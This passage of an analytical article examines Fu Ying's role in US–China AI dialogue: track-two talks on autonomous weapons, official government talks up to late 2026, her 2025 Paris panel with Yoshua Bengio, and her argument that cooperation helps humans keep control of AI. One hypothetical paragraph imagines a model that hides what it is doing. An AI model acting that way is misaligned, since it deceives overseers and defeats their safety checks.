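Checking would be even harder, because the army could switch from the veto mode to the unlinked one with a software change that satellites would not detect. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, writes in the same paper that an observer can hardly tell which drones use AI at all. The scale would also miss some of Fu's greatest worries. A piloted bomber is barely automated, but the result could be just as bad if software chose its targets from contaminated data.

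### What the two teams agreed

Allen's essay lists three points that both teams affirmed: AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, and their developers and operators should be trained for this and held responsible; the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control"; and the talks should continue. The teams shared several worries, among them that machine-learning systems fail in unexpected ways, that their speed could escalate a conflict, and that they could spread to groups outside any government's control. They wanted more testing and more research into AI that people can understand.

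Allen added that these were the views of the experts and "not necessarily their respective governments". The agreement was fairly easy to reach, because nobody defined "appropriate" and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already required "appropriate levels of human judgment". Allen's list contains no prohibition like the one Fu wanted for decision-support systems.

The essays also show how easily the teams could have misunderstood each other. Fu's discussion of international law covers the UN Charter and how large a response a country may make in self-defence. Allen pairs "proportionality" with the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and in that context the term normally means limiting the civilian harm in each attack. A country could follow one of these rules while breaking the other.

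### Glossaries and war games

The teams spent much of the following years on definitions. Xiao said they took encouragement from a glossary of nuclear terms that the five official nuclear powers published in 2022 after a decade of difficult discussion. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, rather than try to write a single definition for each term. Their own glossary came out that August, and by June 2026 there were three reports on terminology.

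The participants also played through imaginary crises. The fifth round used five short scenarios in which autonomous systems escalated a conflict. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the exercises, wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. At some meetings, Chinese and American experts played on the same team. Schneider said that the scenarios allowed them to discuss even AI and nuclear weapons, and that the two sides' choice of scenarios showed what each feared most.

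The joint paper, which CISS posted in part in November 2025, is closer to a debate than a common position. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that the two governments first agree on how to rank the ways an AI-powered crisis could start. They could rank them by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. Kahl, Sun and Xiao comment on her proposal. Kahl suggests practical steps, such as giving notice of exercises with drone swarms and promising not to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems. Xiao (2025) calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". After six years of talks, the experts had produced useful proposals but were still discussing how to choose among them.

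The dialogue had reached its fourteenth round by June 2026. Kahl said in January 2025 that he had led the American delegation for the past couple of years. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, has been involved throughout. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) presents Xiao as the Chinese counterpart at a UN conference that summer. Among the rounds CISS has described in detail, the fifth is the last at which it records Fu speaking for the Chinese side.

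### The governments begin to talk

Joe Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the American delegation consisted of technical experts and the Chinese one of political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Hass called the meeting "shambolic", while Sun, writing for CISS, called it a "cautious but meaningful step". In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

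Official talks resumed under Donald Trump. In April 2026 America's Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as the turning point. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks, and a first exchange took place during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

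After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

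On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still due a week later, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

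The agenda officials have described mostly covers hackers, terrorists and the testing of commercial models. It hardly includes autonomous weapons, the original subject of the Brookings–CISS dialogue. Both governments have also declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

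### How much the dialogue contributed

Kahl has linked the dialogue to the Lima statement. He said the teams had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud the two presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest credited the glossary. Qi wrote that track-two talks had produced "tangible policy impact", but gave no example.

The dates partly support Kahl. Brookings published the teams' understanding on nuclear weapons in April 2024, seven months before Lima, so the experts were not simply repeating the presidents. Forrest's version fits the dates less well, because the glossary appeared only after the teams had reached that understanding. But there is no public evidence of how the idea passed from the experts to the presidents, or that the presidents needed to get it from them. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government wanted human control for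 its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the experts may have made the statement easier to agree on, but they did not change either country's policy.

Hass said he had met scepticism about such talks both in government and since leaving it. The sceptics doubt that people without official posts can influence governments. His colleague David Edelman, also a former official, replied that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and need outsiders to try out ideas that governments can later deny. That is a reasonable defence of holding the talks, but deniability also makes their influence very hard to trace. Xiao was more modest about the talks than some of her colleagues. She thought the experts had come to trust one another, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress and each new round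 of sanctions made meeting harder.

Fu's contribution is clearest at the start of the dialogue, when she took up the American proposal, led the first rounds, and called for official talks almost three years before Biden and Xi endorsed them. The nuclear understanding is harder to credit to her, because neither her essay nor Allen's mentions human control of nuclear weapons. This suggests that the teams agreed on it later.

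## Her public case for US–China cooperation on AI risk

Fu argued publicly that people are more likely to keep control of AI if China and the United States work together. This argument was broader than her talks with Brookings, which were about weapons. She set out an early version of it at the New Economy Forum in Beijing on 21 November 2019, four weeks after the first round of those talks. She shared the session with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Kissinger feared that AI might end the age of reason that began with the Enlightenment. Fu called this a powerful argument, but spoke mostly about governments.

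Fu said that superintelligent AI was still a long way off, although AI already outdid people at some narrow tasks and the range of those tasks was growing quickly. Before China and the United States could discuss how to handle the technology, they had to decide whether to handle it together or as enemies. Neither could "monopolize" the world's technological progress. The United States had the best semiconductor companies and universities, while China had the most users, which helped its companies improve their algorithms faster. Chinese and American researchers had written some 4,000 AI papers together between 2013 and 2017. If Washington forced the two countries apart, she said, China would find other partners or develop its own technology, and American companies would lose influence.

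She also tried to correct what she considered an American misreading of the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the Chinese government issued in July 2017 with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Fu said that the plan's goal for 2030 was for China to become one of the world's AI innovation centres, not the only one. The wording allows this reading because Chinese has no articles and the word the plan uses, *zhuyao*, can mean either "major" or "main". But her Chinese notes also say that by 2030 China should reach a "world-leading" level overall in AI theory, technology and applications, while her English text says only that China should "move to the forefront". Americans who thought China wanted to lead had not misread that part. Fu suggested that China publish careful translations of its major documents, and the difference between her own two texts supports that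 suggestion.

She said that lawmakers traditionally wait for society to reach a consensus, but AI needs rules as soon as people start using it. China responded by encouraging the industry while giving it general guidelines. A government expert committee had issued eight principles that year, including "security and controllability" and "agile governance", and the government planned 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test them.

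### The Paris panel

Fu made the argument again in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change hosted the event, on 9 February according to Fu's article and 10 February according to CISS. The other panelists included Alondra Nelson, who had advised the Biden administration on AI, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had led the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert survey of the risks of advanced AI published in full a few weeks earlier.

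Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" report and said that the Chinese translation ran to around 400 pages and she had not finished it, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. She also joked about the name "AI Safety Institute", which several countries have given to bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. She said China had called its equivalent a network because there were already lots of institutes and "network" emphasised collaboration.

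CISS published a summary in Chinese, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), and in English, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Neither includes the jokes, though the Chinese one describes the discussion as serious but humorous. In both, Fu says that Bengio's report had received much attention in China and that she found one line in it thought-provoking: the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path humanity takes.

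The two accounts also differ on China's problems. The BBC quotes her as saying that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems", and notes that she did not say what had gone wrong. The CISS version says that "risks and challenges" have emerged and that there is urgent demand for regulation and technical solutions. CISS drew on what she said throughout the summit, so its text is not a transcript of the panel. It is the better source for her argument, but the BBC better conveys how she made it. Each speaker conceded something to the other, so "clashes" still seems a strong word for the exchange.

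The network later appeared under the name China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Fu said that many government departments, institutions and companies in China were working on AI safety, and that a network allowed all of them to join. She called it "equivalent" to the foreign institutes. It gave those institutes someone to talk to in China, but a network for sharing information does not necessarily test models, which is the main work of the British institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names the scientists Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao among CnAISDA's leaders and dates its founding to June 2025. That date is too late if CnAISDA is the network that Fu described in February as already established.

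### Three levels of concern

Fu told the panel that people in China worried about AI safety on two levels, and added a third of her own. The first concerned the use of AI in finance, city management, health care and other fields. She said the Chinese government had built on its experience of regulating the internet and tried to balance innovation against risk in these areas.

The second level was the future development of the technology. Fu said little about what might go wrong and mostly listed diplomatic documents. In October 2023 China had published its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which called for a system to test and grade AI risks. It had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain that November. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-led resolution with the support of more than 140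 countries. But that resolution was about building countries' capacity in AI, which has little to do with whether people can control advanced systems.

Fu said that China took part in the Bletchley summit but did not say that she attended. Chinese and Western scientists have also signed joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bengio helped start and which had met five times by April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Fu did not mention these statements in her Paris remarks, so it is unclear whether she signed any.

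Her third level was geopolitical interference. She described a graph of the 2020s on which technological innovation rises exponentially, relations between China and the United States decline, and the two lines cross. The crossing point has no meaning of its own, because the lines measure different things, but the graph illustrates her worry that cooperation was becoming less likely as the need for it grew. She said "some major countries" were trying to shut down the places where humanity could cooperate, just when it most needed to.

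### Open-source AI

Weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful and cheap open-source model, which others could download and modify. Most of the large American companies kept their models closed. Fu said that open-source AI gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that the lack of transparency among the giants "makes people nervous". Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

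Two days after the summit began, Fu reported both his objection and his concession in a South China Morning Post article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). In it she acknowledged that open-source AI "carries risks" but did not explain why the benefits were greater.

If outside researchers find that a closed model will help someone plan a cyberattack, the company can change it that day for every user. Researchers may well find such a flaw sooner in an open model, but the company cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and a criminal can remove whatever safeguards the next version adds. Openness also provides limited transparency, because developers of "open-source" models often release only the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and not the training data. A company with a closed model can let independent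 testers examine it without releasing it to everyone.

Bengio's objection matters more when models can do more harm, and it has become stronger since 2025. Tsinghua AIR reported that in April 2026 the scientists at the fifth international dialogue, including Bengio and Yao, warned that within a year people with limited technical skill might have some of a state's cyberattack abilities. The Brookings–CISS dialogue had discussed misuse by non-state groups that February, according to CISS (2026).

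Fu later gave another reason to support open models, saying they help "restrain monopolistic control". This argument is about who holds power over AI, so it would still apply if open models turned out to be somewhat less safe.

### Does cooperation decide who keeps control?

Fu's central claim in Paris was that if the United States and China could work with the rest of humanity, they "should be able to find a way" to keep AI under control. If countries stayed at odds and even used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

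1. AI may become powerful enough for people to lose control of it.
2. China and the United States lead the field, and neither can monopolise it, so neither can manage the danger alone.
3. If they work together and with other countries, people should be able to keep control.
4. If they turn AI on each other, people are more likely to lose control.
5. So the two countries should cooperate on AI safety in spite of their other disputes.

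The third step is the weakest. Two governments could share everything they know and still not know how to control a system more intelligent than people. MIRI reports that Yi Zeng, one of CnAISDA's own leaders, said in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. In CISS's English summary, Fu says the two countries "will" find a way, but in the Chinese text she says it "should be possible" for humanity to control the machines. The weaker claim is enough to support her conclusion, because cooperation can be worthwhile even if it only improves the odds of control.

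The fourth step is easier to defend. An American company might find that its new model sometimes hides what it is doing, and that a fix would take six months. If a Chinese competitor were three months behind, the company would lose its lead by waiting, and a government that saw the lead as a matter of national security might press it not to wait. If both countries agreed to hold back any model that failed the same test, much of that pressure would go away, but each would need a way to check on the other. Fu did not say in Paris how they could do this.

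She also did not separate cooperation on safety from cooperation on the technology itself. She said combining America's lead in innovation with China's manufacturing and huge market would be the best path to safe and responsible AI. That combination would probably spread AI faster, but she gave no reason why it would make AI safer. Joint work on more capable systems could also lead sooner to the machines she was worried about.

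Fu said that "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. She has a point about the atmosphere, since her colleague Xiao Qian found that each round of sanctions made it harder for the experts to meet. But limits on selling technology do not prevent two governments from discussing safety. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet Union while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. Fu herself had used those two rivals as an example in 2019.

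Fu's explanation in Paris left out China's own conduct, including the Chinese military's plans for AI, which are among the reasons American officials give for the controls. Two days later she told French reporters that "you do not hear the Chinese side defining the relationship with competition", and that nobody should use AI "to promote hegemony", according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025). In 2019 she had been more balanced, saying that no one could deny the competition in science and industry.

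Later disputes have made her account look more one-sided. By May 2026 the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). China Daily (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry called American accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless". These disputes came after Fu spoke in Paris, but they show restrictions and grievances on both sides.

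### Sceptics and supporters

American sceptics have mostly addressed US–China relations in general rather than Fu's argument. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, the political analyst Ian Bremmer said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI, according to GZERO Media (2026). Fu had been nearly as gloomy a year earlier, when she said that few people saw much promise in cooperation. Despite this lack of trust, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI three months after Bremmer spoke. Distrust may well limit what the talks achieve.

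Some Americans have reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argued that Trump was right to raise AI in Beijing. The newest models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, which gives both governments a reason to talk that does not depend on goodwill. MIRI was more hopeful about Chinese intentions. Its memo, which quotes Xiao but not Fu, collected official statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Such statements are easy to make, however, and reveal little about whether China would accept, say, foreign inspections of its data centres.

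Xiao made a more modest case in the American magazine Foreign Policy, shortly before the government talks began in September 2026. She argued that dialogue would not end the competition, but could help the two countries manage shared risks and keep their rivalry from causing a crisis. Xiao's argument is easier to defend than Fu's because it allows the two governments to remain rivals and does not depend on cooperation solving the problem of control.

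### When did she first say it?

Fu presented her line about the machines as something she had told Kissinger in 2019, but it is unclear when she said it. CISS's summary places the exchange at an "AI safety roundtable in Beijing" that Kissinger and Schmidt attended. Her article says the two men were at the China Development Forum, a different annual conference, and joined a discussion of AI safety in Beijing. The line does not appear in her published notes for the New Economy Forum in November 2019 or in two edited versions of them, *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019) and *WHY THE US SHOULD JOIN CHINA IN FUTURE-PROOFING AI TECHNOLOGY* (2020).

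She may have said it at another meeting, or in the discussion after her prepared remarks. In the notes, she expressed a milder form of the idea when she asked whether the two countries would make technology "symbiotic" with humans or use it to hurt each other. But the notes do not mention machines winning, so it is safer to treat the line as something she recalled in 2025. Zhao's news report from Paris, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, presents a slightly different wording as her current opinion and does not mention Kissinger.

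The sources also differ on which risks she meant. According to CISS's summary, she said that China pays close attention to discussions of "AGI risks". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Her article refers to the risks of "generative AI", the much broader class of systems that produce text, images and so on. "AGI" is probably correct, because the Chinese summary spells the term out in full and the article was an edited version of her speech. It also fits her argument better, since she was concerned with machines gaining the upper hand, which is a different problem from chatbots writing convincing lies.

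### The essay on Kissinger's book

Fu's longest recent piece on AI is *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay on *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. It appeared in the Autumn 2025 issue of Horizons, a journal of international affairs, but much of it seems to be about two years older. It uses "more recently" to introduce a White House meeting from May 2023 and says that Europe "is advancing" its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Other passages refer to Chinese policies from September 2025.

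The mixture makes some of her claims hard to interpret. She writes that "the sitting U.S. administration", which could mean Biden's or Trump's, has shown little willingness to discuss AI governance with China. If she meant Biden's, the 2024 Geneva talks are evidence against her claim. Later in the essay, she lists dialogue with the United States among China's achievements.

Fu writes that people who have seen the suffering of war can come to reject it, but AI only follows rules and looks for the best outcome. She therefore thinks it is dangerous to let AI make decisions about risk that depend on human nature. She also passes on the book's warning that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, since people can develop it on any networked computer. Her Paris argument left out this problem. The book proposes that the two countries start by agreeing on a shared vocabulary and learning each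 other's red lines, much as the Brookings–CISS teams had been trying to do.

Fu criticises the book for relying on Western history and thought and for paying little attention to developing countries. She also complains that it raises more questions than it answers. In her own section on Chinese policy, she lists rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and the labelling of AI-made content, along with a safety framework updated in September 2025, and concludes that China has taken a responsible approach. She does not say what any of the rules require of a company, or whether the government has enforced them.

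### How her views changed

Fu's main argument hardly changed between 2019 and 2025, but she became more concerned about advanced AI and more critical of the United States. In 2019 she treated superintelligence as a distant prospect and blamed "some people in Washington" for wanting to separate the two economies. By 2025 she was citing Chinese interest in the risks of AGI and describing a sustained American effort to hold China back. She had also begun to defend open-source AI.

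She seems to have written little about AI since the Horizons essay. Apart from a summary of her Paris remarks, the articles China-US Focus lists for 2025 are about Asian security, fentanyl and the Munich conference. Her reflections on the February 2026 Munich conference dealt mainly with Europe. According to China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* (2026), she thought Marco Rubio's speech was more courteous than JD Vance's the year before but no different in policy, and saw an opening for China to advance "technological cooperation".

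By then Chinese officials were saying nearly everything in her case themselves. People's Daily (2026) reported that in July 2026 Xi encouraged open-source AI and called for measures to prevent a loss of control. In September Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said that the two countries had no choice but to cooperate because human survival might be at stake, according to Chen and Jiang's *傅聪答凤凰：事关人类生存，中美必须在AI问题上合作* (2026). A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

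Her remarks in Paris also did not go far beyond the Chinese government's position. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". Her remark that AI development in China was "full of problems" was franker than most official statements, but CISS left it out of its summary.
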